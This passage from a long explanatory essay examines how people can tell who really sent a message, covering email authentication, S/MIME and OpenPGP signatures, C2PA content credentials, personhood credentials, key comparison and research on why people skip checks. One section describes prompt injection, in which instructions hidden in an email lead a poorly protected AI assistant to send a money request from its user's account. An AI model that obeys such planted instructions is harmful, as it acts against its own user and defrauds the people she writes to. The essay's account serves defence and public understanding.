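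Tom's email passes all three checks. Suppose an impostor registers farrnhouse.example, with an "r" and an "n" in place of the "m", publishes a server list and a key for it, and writes as tom@farrnhouse.example. That email also passes, because the impostor owns the domain and authorized the message.

| Email | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom writes from his own address | Pass | Pass | Pass |
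| Impostor writes from the look-alike domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Impostor logs in to Tom's account | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Impostor's own server puts Tom's real address in the From line | Pass, for the impostor's domain | Pass, for the impostor's domain | Fail |

Email authentication checks catch unauthorized use of a domain, but not look-alike domains or false display names. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, states that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorized its use. An impostor can open a free account with a large provider, enter your friend's name as the display name and pass every check. Many phone apps show only that name until the reader taps it.

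The checks also don't show which person at a domain sent an email. The alleged New York fraudsters sometimes sent their emails through services such as DocuSign, and an email that DocuSign really sends will normally pass the checks for DocuSign's domain.

Still, if the From line contains exactly the address the woman has stored for Tom and the email passes DMARC, it almost certainly came through his account or his provider. She has to compare the addresses herself or let her address book do it.

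### What happens to a forged address

A domain's owner can use a published policy to ask receiving providers to do nothing about an email that fails DMARC, to quarantine it (usually in the spam folder) or to reject it. Providers don't have to comply.

Länge and colleagues checked the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. The share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6 to 58.4 per cent. The share with the setting they recommend, which rejects all forgeries and sends the owner reports about them, rose from 13.1 to 14.8 per cent. In April, about half of the valid records specified no action against forgeries, at least for some addresses. Eleven domains had a policy that the standard doesn't allow, often because of a misspelling such as "quarantinei".

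Other samples give different rates of enforcement. The Internet Society, a non-profit, found that 58.1 per cent of the domains it observed had a record, and that 64 per cent of those, or about 37 per cent of all the domains, had a policy of quarantine or rejection. EasyDMARC (2026), which sells email security, found records on 52.1 per cent of 1.8 million domains and enforcement on about 23 per cent. SPF is similarly common. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 56.5 per cent of about 12.8 million domains.

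Owners have reason to hesitate, because a strict policy can block genuine mail. If Tom's email reaches the woman through a forwarding service, the last server isn't on his domain's list, so SPF fails. If a mailing list adds a footer, the contents no longer match the DKIM signature.

Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required anyone who sends their users 5,000 or more emails a day to publish a DMARC record, and Microsoft followed in 2025. A record meets the minimum requirement even if its policy is to take no action against messages that fail the DMARC check. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a revised DMARC in May 2026 and moved it onto its formal standards track, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

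These percentages are of domains, not messages. Most people send email from a few big providers, so the woman's own mail could be much better or worse protected than average.

### Signing as a person

A DKIM key belongs to a whole domain, while two older schemes, S/MIME and OpenPGP, give each user a key. The sister's mail program signs the body of her email with her private key, and the woman's program checks the signature and shows a seal or a tick.

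A signature identifies the sister only if the key is really hers. In S/MIME, a company called a certificate authority signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a certain email address. For a basic certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant can receive mail there, so an impostor can get a valid certificate for an address that resembles the sister's. In OpenPGP, people make their own keys and can put any name on them, so the woman has to confirm the key with her sister first, as with a safety number.

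Personal signing can help with account takeover, though. If the sister's private key is on her laptop, an impostor who has stolen only her email password can't sign as her. Signing doesn't help if her employer's mail system holds the key and signs for whoever logs in.

Very few people sign their email. The best measurement comes from *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022), a study of 81.6 million emails and 37,089 users at one large university. Only 5.46 per cent of the users had ever signed or encrypted anything with either scheme, and 2.8 per cent of the emails had a signature. In a survey reported by *Secure Email* (2021), 18 per cent of participants used S/MIME and 64 per cent had never heard of it, though people who answer a survey on secure email probably care more about it than most.

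S/MIME is more common inside companies and governments. *SoK* (2018), a review of email security, attributes this to its central management of certificates, which suits organizations but deters individuals. Colleagues at some workplaces may therefore sign their email, but a signed email from a relative would be a little unusual.

### Seals that mislead and seals that nobody misses

Even a reader who checks for a valid signature may see a fake one. Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2019), in *Johnny, you are fired!*, tried to fake the display of a valid signature in 25 widely used mail programs. They succeeded in 14 of the 20 that supported OpenPGP and 15 of the 22 that supported S/MIME, without breaking any cryptography.

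Some of the attacks reused an old email. An impostor who has one signed message from the sister can put it in a hidden part of a new email and write something else in the visible part. The mail program checks the hidden part, finds a valid signature and shows the seal beside the impostor's words. In other attacks, the impostor signed the email with their own key but made the program display the sister's address, or drew a convincing seal inside the message.

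Müller and colleagues reported the flaws to the software makers, so the 2019 count doesn't describe today's programs. The underlying difficulty remains, because an email can contain parts from several sources and the program has to show one seal for all of them.

A good display helps somewhat. In 2005, Simson Garfinkel and Robert Miller at MIT asked 43 people with no experience of secure email to handle messages for a fictional political campaign. Some of the emails were forged requests for confidential information. A special version of the mail program coloured each message according to whether the sender had signed it and whether the program had seen that key before. The colours made people significantly less likely to fall for the forgeries overall. But forgeries in which a known colleague seemed to write from a new address still worked well, and the text about the rent follows the same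 pattern.

Colours and seals also help only if people notice when they are missing. The largest test of this comes from web browsers. Some websites pay for an "extended validation" certificate, for which an authority checks that the organization legally exists, and browsers used to show the organization's name next to the web address. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) showed the name to one group of Google Chrome users and hid it from another. Hiding it made no meaningful difference to people's behaviour, such as whether they entered a password or card details. The researchers concluded that such indicators don't work in modern browsers and recommended active warnings when something is wrong.

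Mozilla moved the company's name out of the Firefox browser's address bar the same year. Hofmann (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, cited "serious doubts whether users notice the absence of positive security indicators" as a reason. If people don't notice that a company's name is missing when they type in a card number, the woman is unlikely to notice that a small seal is missing from an email that appears to come from her sister.

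### Logos and badges

Some mail programs show a company's logo beside its emails. Under a scheme called BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification), a domain with a strict DMARC policy can publish a logo. Gmail adds a blue tick if an authority has confirmed that the company owns the logo as a trademark. In 2023, fraudsters got Gmail to show the logo and tick of the delivery company UPS beside a fake email, because Gmail relied on a version of the domain checks that was too weak. Google then tightened its rules. The scheme is for organizations with brands, so a relative's email would never have the tick.

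Each social media platform decides what its account badges mean. In November 2022, Twitter (now X) began selling its blue tick for $8 a month without checking buyers' names. Someone bought one for an account that posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Meta sells a badge on Facebook and Instagram but asks for government identification. LinkedIn offers free checks of identity documents and work email addresses, which could help you assess a message from a supposed colleague.

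A badge based on documents makes it harder to open a new account in the sister's name, which is situation (a). In situation (b), the badge stays on the account, so the impostor benefits from it. Few private people have badges, so the woman can't treat the lack of one as suspicious.

### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed records of where a photo, recording or document came from. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft helped to found. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), explains how the records work. A camera, editing program or AI image generator attaches a signed record of how the file was made and edited. If someone later alters the record or the content, the signature no longer matches.

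The signer is usually a company or a device. Suppose the supposed sister sends a photo of an eviction notice, and its credentials list a certain model of camera as the source. This doesn't show the woman that her sister sent the photo, because an impostor could own the same model. Young and colleagues warn that valid credentials don't prove that the content is true, and that viewers should trust the content only as far as they trust the signer.

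A device can also sign something it shouldn't. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6 III camera after a photographer found that its multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image the camera hadn't properly captured. If someone photographs a fake picture on a screen, the camera will accurately record that it took a photograph.

Recent devices that can create credentials include Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon. Photos often lose their credentials when sent to a friend's phone. A screenshot doesn't carry them over, and some apps discard the attached data when they compress a photo. A watermark hidden in the picture itself can link back to the stored record, though a skilled attacker can remove that too.

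Laws may make credentials more common. As of January 2026, California's AI Transparency Act was due to require large platforms to detect and show provenance data from January 2027, and makers of phones and cameras to offer it on devices they produce from 2028.

### Credentials for plain text

Until recently, credentials for text worked only in files that have a place to store the record, such as PDFs and Office documents. The C2PA standard now has a method for plain text. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes this method for the Unicode Technical Committee, which oversees the standard that gives every character a number.

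Unicode includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally tell software which form of the preceding character to show. A byte of data has 256 possible values, so C2PA's method turns each byte of the signed record into one variation selector and adds these characters to the text. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* notes that the characters remain when someone copies and pastes the text. It also offers two other methods, for web pages and for structured files such as computer code.

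Constable and Hadley object that this breaks Unicode's rules, because the characters no longer modify anything, but they accept that the design is unlikely to disrupt searching or display. Size is also a problem for phone messages. If a record took up 2,000 bytes, a hypothetical but modest figure, the invisible characters would fill nearly 60 ordinary SMS messages. An internet messaging app could carry them more easily.

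Anyone who wants to hide a text's origin can delete the invisible characters or retype the words. Credentials for text may be useful to a newspaper that wants readers to recognize its articles, but they don't help the woman much. The impostor has no reason to leave in a record showing that a chatbot wrote the text about the rent, and a record signed by the chatbot's maker wouldn't show who asked for the text.

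Another approach is to watermark the wording by having the model slightly favour certain words in a pattern that software can look for later. Young and colleagues report that paraphrasing weakens every such method and that detection works less well on short texts, such as most personal messages.

### What a missing label means

A reader might treat a missing signature as a bad sign. The likelihood ratio shows why that is usually wrong. Suppose the sister signs 2.8 per cent of her emails, like the university's users on average, and an impostor never manages to sign as her. An unsigned email is then certain from an impostor and 97.2 per cent probable from the sister, so

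likelihood ratio = 0.972 / 1 ≈ 0.97

If the chance that the email is genuine starts at 20 per cent, the missing signature lowers it to 19.5. If the sister instead signs 99 emails in 100, the ratio is 0.01, and the missing signature lowers the chance to about 0.2 per cent. So the woman can learn much from a missing signature only if she notices it is missing and knows that her sister nearly always signs. An innocent reason, such as a new phone without the key, would make the missing signature less suspicious.

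*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that provenance in general can raise confidence in verified content but can't label everything else, because some content comes from outside the system and some loses its provenance record on the way.

Labelling AI content also tempts people to trust whatever has no label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes research on the implied truth effect, in which people find items without warnings more credible when others in the set have them, even after someone explains how the labelling works. If readers are used to seeing labels on AI text, an impostor who removes the label from a chatbot's message could therefore seem more credible.

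### How people react to provenance labels

In 2023, Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with and without provenance information. The information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it showed that someone had combined several images. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest pictures. Someone might likewise doubt a relative's genuine photo if an app had damaged its record.

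Later studies have mostly tested labels that mark content as AI-made. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment in which such labels lowered trust in headlines, even true ones, because people assumed that AI had written the whole article. It also describes a similar study by Li and Yang, in which labels had no significant effect on how accurate or credible articles seemed, or on whether people would share them.

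More detailed labels may work better. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 participants rated how much they trusted pieces of text, some of which contained AI fabrications. With a plain "Made with AI" banner, participants gave true text an average rating of 6.70 and fabricated text 5.04. With a sidebar that showed how much of the text had verified sources, the averages were 8.08 and 3.93, a gap two and a half times as wide. Such a sidebar only works for text with claims that software can look up, and the message about the rent has none.

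All of these experiments used posts, articles or pictures for a general audience. They measured whether people believed the content, but the woman has to decide whether to believe the sender. Still, the results suggest that she would infer more from a label than it supports, whether it made her more trusting or less.

### Proving that a sender is a person

*Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a proposed credential that shows its holder is a human being. A person first enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that the applicant is real and hasn't enrolled before. The person can then use the credential with many online services. Each service receives a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a valid credential exists without revealing the credential or the holder's name.

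A credential showing that its holder is a person wouldn't tell the woman whether her sister wrote the message. A human impostor could hold a genuine credential. Her sister would also pass the check if a chatbot had written the text for her, and a chatbot using somebody's credential might pass too.

The credential could still make mass fraud more expensive, because a service can limit how many accounts each person opens. In the earlier invented example, a model researches and writes texts that make 75 pence each on average. Suppose a fraudster pays someone £20 to use their credential. If the account sends 1,000 texts before the service closes it, the credential costs two pence a text and barely reduces the profit. If recipients report the account and the service closes it after 20 texts, the credential costs £1 a text and the fraud loses money. The benefit would depend largely on how fast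 services act on reports.

The most serious objection to verifying identity online is that some people, such as a whistleblower or a woman hiding from a violent husband, may need to write anonymously. Supporters of personhood credentials reply that these prove someone is a person without revealing a name, but for the same reason they can't show that a message is from a particular relative. A credential that did would have to identify the sender, at least to the people she writes to. Two people who know each other can already confirm each other's identity by comparing encryption keys, without anyone issuing a credential.

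A credential can also let organizations follow people from one service to another. In 2024, a group of cryptographers argued that this could happen under the technical plan for the European Union's digital identity wallet, an app meant to let people prove facts about themselves. Each credential would carry the same signature wherever its owner showed it, they said, so services could compare records and recognize the person. If people are issued many single-use credentials instead, services can't match them without the issuer's help. Zero-knowledge proofs can prevent matching even with that help, but phones' security chips and existing standards have been slow to support the newer cryptography.

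Credentials also give power to whoever issues them. An issuer can refuse or cancel a credential, and people without identity documents or a recent phone may never get one. Supporters suggest having several competing issuers and making credentials voluntary, but people would have little choice if every large messaging service asked for one.

Some designs enrol people by scanning their bodies. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems, describes one that scans the iris. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the iris-scanning project Worldcoin to stop collecting data in the country. A leaked iris scan is worse than a leaked password because people can't change their irises. Credentials based on passports or other documents don't have this problem.

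### When an assistant sends the message

Suppose the sister really is short of money. She has an AI assistant connected to her email and tells it to sort out the rent. It emails the woman from the sister's usual address, asks for £400 and signs off with two kisses, copied from her sent mail. The email passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. If the sister's mail program signs with S/MIME, it also has a valid personal signature.

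This is situation (d). The signature shows that the sender had access to the key. It can't show whether the sister read the message or meant to ask her sister for money.

If the woman calls and asks, "Did you send me an email?", her sister may honestly say no, and they may both conclude that someone has hacked the sister's account. "Do you need £400?" is a better question, because the woman cares less about who typed the request than about whether her sister wants the money and where it should go.

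An outsider may also be able to make the sister's AI assistant send a message. In an attack called prompt injection, the outsider hides instructions in an email to her, and a poorly protected assistant that reads the email may follow them. The resulting message would come from her account, in her style and signed with her key, so signatures and key checks would miss the attack. Unfamiliar-device alerts would miss it too, because no impostor would have logged in.

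Email has long had a way to show that one person sent a message for another. The From line names the author, and a separate Sender line can name the secretary who sent it. Some mail programs then show the words "on behalf of". But an assistant with direct access to the account doesn't need to fill in the Sender line, and DMARC doesn't check it. Another old field, Auto-Submitted, marks automatic replies so that two machines don't keep answering each other, but readers seldom see it.

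Newer proposals would mark either the text or the assistant. Constable and Hadley mention a 2025 proposal for two invisible Unicode characters to indicate AI's role in plain text. The Unicode committee generally agreed with reviewers that such information belongs in a document's formatting, not in its characters. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose giving each assistant its own credential, linked to the user's credential and to a signed statement of what the user has allowed the assistant to do. A service could then refuse a payment request from an assistant that had permission only to arrange meetings. This would help the woman only if her mail program checked the statement and showed her the result in words she understood.

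The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose AI generates text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing, so a chatbot that tidied up the sister's own email might not have to mark it. The Act also requires that human readers be told about AI-generated text, but only when the text is published on matters of public interest, so family messages aren't covered.

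People also have a reason not to label their messages as AI-written. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether they chose to disclose it or had to. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes a study by Jakesch and others in which participants read human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in it only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, much like the mixture of messages that family inboxes increasingly contain.

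Friends seem to mind for a more personal reason. In 2023, Bingjie Liu and colleagues asked 208 adults to imagine sending a long-standing friend a message about a problem or a birthday, then showed them the friend's reply. Those who learned that the friend had used AI to improve the reply were less satisfied with the friendship than those who thought the friend had written it alone, and felt that the friend had made less effort. Participants reacted similarly when the friend had got help from another person, so they weren't objecting mainly to the use of AI.

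## Why do people who know about these checks skip them?

In CommBank's survey, 74 per cent of people agreed that they should set up a code word, but only 20 per cent had one. The most likely reasons for such gaps are that checks take time, impostors are rare and most checks need another person's help. The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Field data show how rare attacks are, and a small experiment suggests that people miss attacks when they are rare. The argument that skipping checks is sensible rests mostly on arithmetic. Much of what researchers know about awkwardness comes from one man's diary, and claims about fear are largely conjecture.

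### When skipping a check makes sense

The woman opens a text from her sister because she wants to read it and reply. Checking who sent it is a side task, and she has many others. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are usually being rational. Everybody who follows the advice pays for it in time, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. On average, advice is worth following only if

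cost < Δ*p* × *H*

where Δ*p* is how much the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and *H* is the harm a victim suffers.

Herley applied this to the advice to read web addresses carefully. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37 per cent of users a year and that each victim spent ten hours sorting it out, which averages 2.2 minutes a year per user. Reading addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much time as it would save even if it prevented all phishing.

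The same reasoning applies to checks on messages. Suppose, with invented figures, that the woman has 50 contacts and values her time at £12 an hour. Being deceived by an impostor would cost her £1,000 in money and time, and has a one in 400 chance of happening in any year, so her average loss is £2.50 a year. A man-in-the-middle attack would do the same damage, but its yearly chance is only one in 100,000.

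If everyone gets a new key every three years, each of her 50 safety numbers changes about twice in that time, once for her phone and once for her contact's, so she would have to compare about 33 numbers a year. Suppose also that she gets two requests for money a year, and that calling back would stop nine frauds in ten.

| Check | Her time per year | Cost of her time | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
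| Ask for proof with 20 messages a day, at half a minute each | 61 hours | £730 | £2.50 at most |
| Compare every changed safety number, at five minutes each | 2.8 hours | £33 | 1p |
| Call back about two requests for money, at five minutes each | 10 minutes | £2 | £2.25 |

On these figures, she would be right not to compare keys with everyone, and calling back about money would be only just worthwhile. If her yearly chance of being deceived were below about one in 450, calling back would not be worthwhile either. Nobody has measured that chance well. In AARP's survey, about 38 per cent of US adults said they had at some time lost money to fraud or had sensitive information stolen and misused. Spread over 30 years of adult life, that is about 1.3 per cent a year for all kinds of fraud. A yearly chance of one in 400 for fraud by people posing as friends or relatives is therefore plausible,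 but could easily be too high.

The result is very different when more money is at stake. If a five-minute call costs a bank $10 in staff time, it is worth making before a $2.85 million transfer even if only one such request in 285,000 is fraudulent.

Herley's figures are also old. He put phishing losses at 33 cents a year for each American online. Gallup's estimate of $68 billion for all scams in 2025 works out at about $250 per adult, which would justify many hours of precautions. However, only some of those scams involve someone posing as a person the victim knows. Averages also understate how much a sudden loss of £1,000 hurts someone with little money, which is one reason people buy insurance.

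The formula shows when a check is worthwhile, but people may skip checks for other reasons. If they skip them because the checks aren't worthwhile, we would expect people in more danger to check more. *Averting Security Theater* (Fassl, 2024) cites a survey of Telegram users in Iran, where the government watches its critics closely. In that survey, 29.6 per cent said they had used the app's key comparison. That seems high, given that hardly anyone makes such checks elsewhere, but the survey had no comparison group and relied on what people remembered.

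Another case he describes suggests the opposite. In 2018, Dutch police announced they had read 258,000 messages on IronChat, an encrypted messenger they said criminals used. Reporters found that the police had most likely replaced the users' keys, which would make this a rare known man-in-the-middle attack. People hiding crimes from the police had a strong reason to compare keys, but either few did or those who did failed to warn the others.

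### Looking for something that is almost never there

Fraud from a familiar account is very rare as a share of messages. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) examined phishing from hijacked staff accounts, which is situation (b). One of its datasets contained 25.7 million emails from employees and 70 known incidents, or about one per 367,000 emails. A single incident can involve many emails, and others probably went unnoticed, but an employee could still read work email for years without receiving a phishing email from a colleague's account.

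People seem to get worse at noticing attacks as attacks become rarer. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, who asked three groups to tell malicious emails from legitimate ones. One group's emails were 20 per cent malicious, another's 5 per cent and the last's 1 per cent. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1 per cent group, and accuracy fell faster as attacks became rarer.

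The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky. Each handled 300 emails, so people in the 1 per cent group saw about three attacks each. If the groups were equal in size, the result for the rarest attacks depends on about 33 malicious emails. Psychologists have found the same effect in other tasks, which makes it more believable. But even 1 per cent is thousands of times more common than the incidents in the workplace data, and a laboratory experiment can't reproduce that lower rate because people would have to read 367,000 emails.

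Suspicion alone can lead people to reject genuine messages. In a laboratory task reported in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants threw away 66 per cent of phishing emails but also 22 per cent of genuine ones. Participants who were better at recognizing phishing tended to be worse at recognizing genuine email, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). They chose to look for more information about only 7 or 8 per cent of emails, whether genuine or not. They mostly decided from the email itself, like someone who judges a text by its style.

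### Alarms that are almost always false

A notice that a contact's key has changed is meant to make rare attacks easier to spot. The invented figures used earlier assume that each contact's key changes innocently once every three years and that each contact has a one in 1,000 chance of being hijacked in a given year. With 50 contacts, the woman would see about 17 innocent notices a year and one caused by a hijacking every 20 years. She would learn from experience that the notices mean somebody has a new phone.

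People learned a similar lesson from web browsers, which warn them when a website's certificate is invalid or out of date. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. The warnings came from legitimate sites with badly managed certificates, while phishing sites mostly had no certificates and so triggered no warning. He also cites a survey by Sunshine and others of more than 400 people, most of whom ignored the warnings in a wide range of conditions.

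People respond less to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, even if it is accurate. Psychologists call this habituation. *APOLLO* (2024), which describes a tool for explaining phishing emails to users, reports that people pay less attention to a familiar warning even when the risk is different. It also cites research in which warnings that changed their appearance resisted habituation significantly better. But changing a warning's appearance doesn't prevent false alarms, so people may eventually learn to ignore the new designs too.

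Fewer false alarms would help more. The software tested on the 25.7 million workplace emails caught 62 of the 70 known incidents and raised 62 false alarms. A person would have good reason to act on its alarms, because half of them were real, compared with about one in 330 key-change notices in the example.

### One researcher's diary

Matthias Fassl, whose attempt to compare keys with his messenger contacts was described earlier, designed the project to find out why even security researchers rarely compare keys. He understood the threat and knew how to use the apps, so ignorance couldn't explain his failures. He used autoethnography, a method in which researchers study their own experiences and relate them to the customs of the people around them.

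From 3 September 2021 to 26 January 2022, Fassl tried to compare keys with as many contacts as possible on Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram. He wrote in a diary whenever he thought about the task, describing what had prompted the thought, what happened and how he felt. After two months he grouped the entries by theme. He noticed that he often forgot the task and therefore didn't record the chances he had missed, so he set a regular reminder to do so. By the end he had written 69 entries, compared keys successfully 17 times and identified seven missed opportunities.

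Fassl divides the process into noticing that a contact needs checking, arranging to meet, finding a suitable moment, persuading the contact and comparing the keys. Most of his difficulties came before either person opened the app. Meeting someone only to scan a code seemed absurd to him, so he waited for walks, meals and coffee breaks. Even then he put off asking, because too many people were at the table or because stopping in a park might block someone's way. On a night out with a friend, he decided to ask later, and it was a month before he remembered that comparing keys had been the point of the meeting.

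He found close friends easiest to ask, but he already talked to them in person and so had less need to secure their messages. He found it hard to arrange meetings with people he knew less well, because an invitation would suggest that he wanted a closer friendship. Asking was simplest when exchanging phone numbers for the first time, or at gatherings such as Christmas that somebody else organized.

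Most of the people he asked agreed, but almost all needed help starting the comparison, including some who had done it before. Another security researcher was the hardest to persuade, and questioned the encryption, the threat and whether the attack was practical. Some contacts became defensive and explained why they didn't usually take precautions, so he had to assure them that he wasn't criticizing their habits.

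He felt proud when he completed a check, but overwhelmed by having to remember who still needed one. The apps sometimes confused him too. One conversation stayed marked as verified after the contact bought a new phone, and he never found out why.

Fassl's diary gives less support than one might expect to the common idea that asking a friend for proof implies distrust. He worried about interrupting people, and they worried about looking careless, but he doesn't report that anyone felt accused of being an impostor. However, they were usually sitting in front of him, so their identity was rarely in doubt. A woman who answers her sister's plea for rent money with "Prove it's you" might cause more offence, but this is conjecture.

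The study's counts of successes and failures can't show how often other people would succeed. It covers one man, a self-described introvert from central Europe, during a pandemic that forced him to postpone some meetings. He was trying to check everyone, which he says he wouldn't normally do, and keeping the diary made him think about checking more often. His co-author, who read the diary to look for anything he had missed, came from a similar background.

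Fassl struggled even though he is an expert, and he argues in Innovations Report that other people would probably have found the task much harder. His contacts also knew that security was his job and could hardly refuse without seeming rude. But someone who wanted to check only a sister and a parent would avoid most of the planning that wore him out.

### Two people have to prepare

You can set a stronger password alone, but comparing keys or agreeing on a code word takes two people, so one reluctant person is enough to stop the check. If one person in five were willing to do their part, and friends' willingness were unrelated, both people would be willing in only 4 per cent of pairs. The real share is probably higher because friends and relatives influence one another.

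Fassl tried to share the work by asking contacts to remember the comparison the next time they met, but none did. One contact did arrange a meeting after he had only vaguely suggested it.

People also have to prepare before they feel any need to. A code word agreed in the same chat as a doubtful request is useless, because an impostor would know it too. This may partly explain why many people approve of code words but few have one, though the surveys didn't cover why people hadn't set one up.

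### What people think the danger is

Some people skip a check because they misunderstand the threat. Someone who hears that a chat is "end-to-end encrypted" may assume that the app has confirmed who is at the other end. Others expect an impostor to sound wrong, so they listen for a familiar voice. The student pairs in Vaziripour and colleagues' laboratory study did this when they were supposed to be looking for a man in the middle. Even after a successful comparison, Fassl's contacts often asked him what it had achieved.

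Better design can correct some of this. Fassl and his colleagues worked with ordinary users to develop new ways of comparing keys, then tested them online with 131 people. A version that looked like a combination lock gave participants a better understanding than Signal's design of which attackers the check would stop. But the researchers couldn't show that it was easier or more pleasant to use, and they didn't test whether anyone would use it in everyday life.

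Understanding the threats may not be enough to make people do the checks. A 2016 study by De Luca and others, quoted in Fassl's conference slides, compared how experts and non-experts used messaging apps. The experts understood the technology and the threats much better, but their insecure behaviour was "roughly identical" to the non-experts'. The experts may have judged that the risk didn't justify the trouble, as Herley would predict, or they may have skipped the checks out of habit like everyone else.

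### Believing first

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains more broadly why doubt doesn't arise. In his truth-default theory, set out in 2014, he argues that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it is false. They start to wonder only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that conflicts with known facts or a warning from somebody else. Most people are honest most of the time, so believing them is usually correct, and this habit also makes conversation possible.

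Most deception experiments can't test this idea, because asking participants whether someone is lying makes them think about lying. In 2019, David Clare and Levine asked people to list their thoughts about true and false messages before mentioning deception. Few of the thoughts were about whether the speaker was honest.

The psychologist Chris Street disputes that people believe others by default. In his account, people have few reliable signs of lying to go on, so they make an informed guess from what they know about the situation. They usually guess that a speaker is honest because speakers usually are, but they lean towards disbelief where they expect lies.

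Several experiments described earlier fit Street's view. People who knew that fakes were included often rejected real friends' messages and real voices. But Levine can explain those results too, because telling participants about fakes is the kind of warning that would make them suspicious. Both theories predict that the woman will believe an ordinary text from her sister's account. They were developed to explain whether people believe a statement, so applying them to whether people believe who sent it needs separate tests.

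Fear and urgency may keep people from checking even after they become suspicious. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in the Recognition of Phishing Emails* says that deadlines and multitasking are thought to impair email users' judgement. But in a study by Gohsen and colleagues, distracted listeners generally did no worse than undistracted ones. Researchers can't ethically put people through a fake kidnapping, so the best evidence on fear comes from what victims say afterwards. Their accounts can't show how many people in the same position stayed calm and called to check.

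### What has changed behaviour

Defaults have the best record because they work even for people who never think about security. In a survey Fassl conducted with other colleagues, 86.8 per cent of participants reported having automatic updates turned on for their phone apps, compared with 47.7 per cent in an earlier study. iPhone users turned automatic updates off more often than Android users, and the researchers suspect this was because the setting was easier to find. The survey was about updates, not messages, but encryption in messaging apps also spread by being on by default. Signal also checks a user's own key by default, though the user still has to tap to check a contact.

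Prompts can work when they appear at the right moment. In the laboratory, the redesigned version of Signal tripled the share of pairs who completed a key comparison, but nobody knows whether people would still respond after a year of prompts. Participants in the update survey considered frequent notifications unimportant and took rare ones more seriously. This suggests that people would pay more attention to a prompt that appears when a new number asks for money than to one that appears every time a contact changes phones.

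One participant's answer in the same survey is a reason to make some steps compulsory: "Since I can delay the update, it is apparently not an important update." An app that lets people dismiss a check may give them the same impression. In her doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, Verena Distler proposes adding deliberate friction when a security decision matters, while keeping the rest of an app pleasant enough that people don't abandon it. Her proposal is a framework for designers, not evidence from a field trial. It also fits Herley's argument, because a compulsory step takes little effort overall if people rarely encounter it.

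Training has done much less. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested it on 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm and found it ineffective.

A group can keep up a check out of habit even when it has no practical use. As a young man, Fassl belonged to a circle of friends who checked one another's PGP keys although they never sent encrypted email. The checks showed that they belonged to a community that cared about privacy. During his diary study, people at some gatherings tried a comparison after watching him do one. A family that asks for the code word every Christmas might keep the habit in the same way. These are one man's observations, and nobody seems to have tested the idea in families.

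### Who should do the work?

Herley concludes that security experts need educating more than users do. He argues that the experts exaggerate the danger by describing the worst case, and treat users' time as if it had no value. He estimates that an hour of every online American's time is worth $2.6 billion. David Platt took up the argument in *When Security Doesn't Make Sense* (2011), a column for software developers. He told them that when users ignore instructions, the fault lies with the developers who should have known they would.

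The people who design messaging apps and the institutions that move the money would have more reason to prevent these frauds if they had to cover the losses. Herley notes that American banks already absorbed nearly all losses from unauthorized transfers. But someone who falls for an impostor usually sends the money herself, and American law then protects her much less. In Britain, rules that took effect in October 2024 require banks to refund most victims of such frauds up to £85,000, though banks can hold back up to £100. If the woman paid £400 to an impostor by bank transfer, she would probably get at least £300 back, so her bank would have more to gain from a check than she would.

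The main objection to removing users from the process is that no system can determine whom the user means. The phone company can identify the number that sent the text, Signal can identify the key that belongs to the account, and the bank can identify the owner of the account that will receive the money. None of them can detect that the woman thinks she is writing to her sister. If she saves the impostor's number under her sister's name, her phone will show that name on every later message from it.

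This objection doesn't justify leaving all the work to her. Her phone could offer to call her sister's first number when she saved a second one, and her bank could ask whether a request to pay someone new had come by text. Either prompt would appear when it mattered, so she wouldn't have to remember to check through years of genuine messages. Only she could judge whether the person who answered was her sister.
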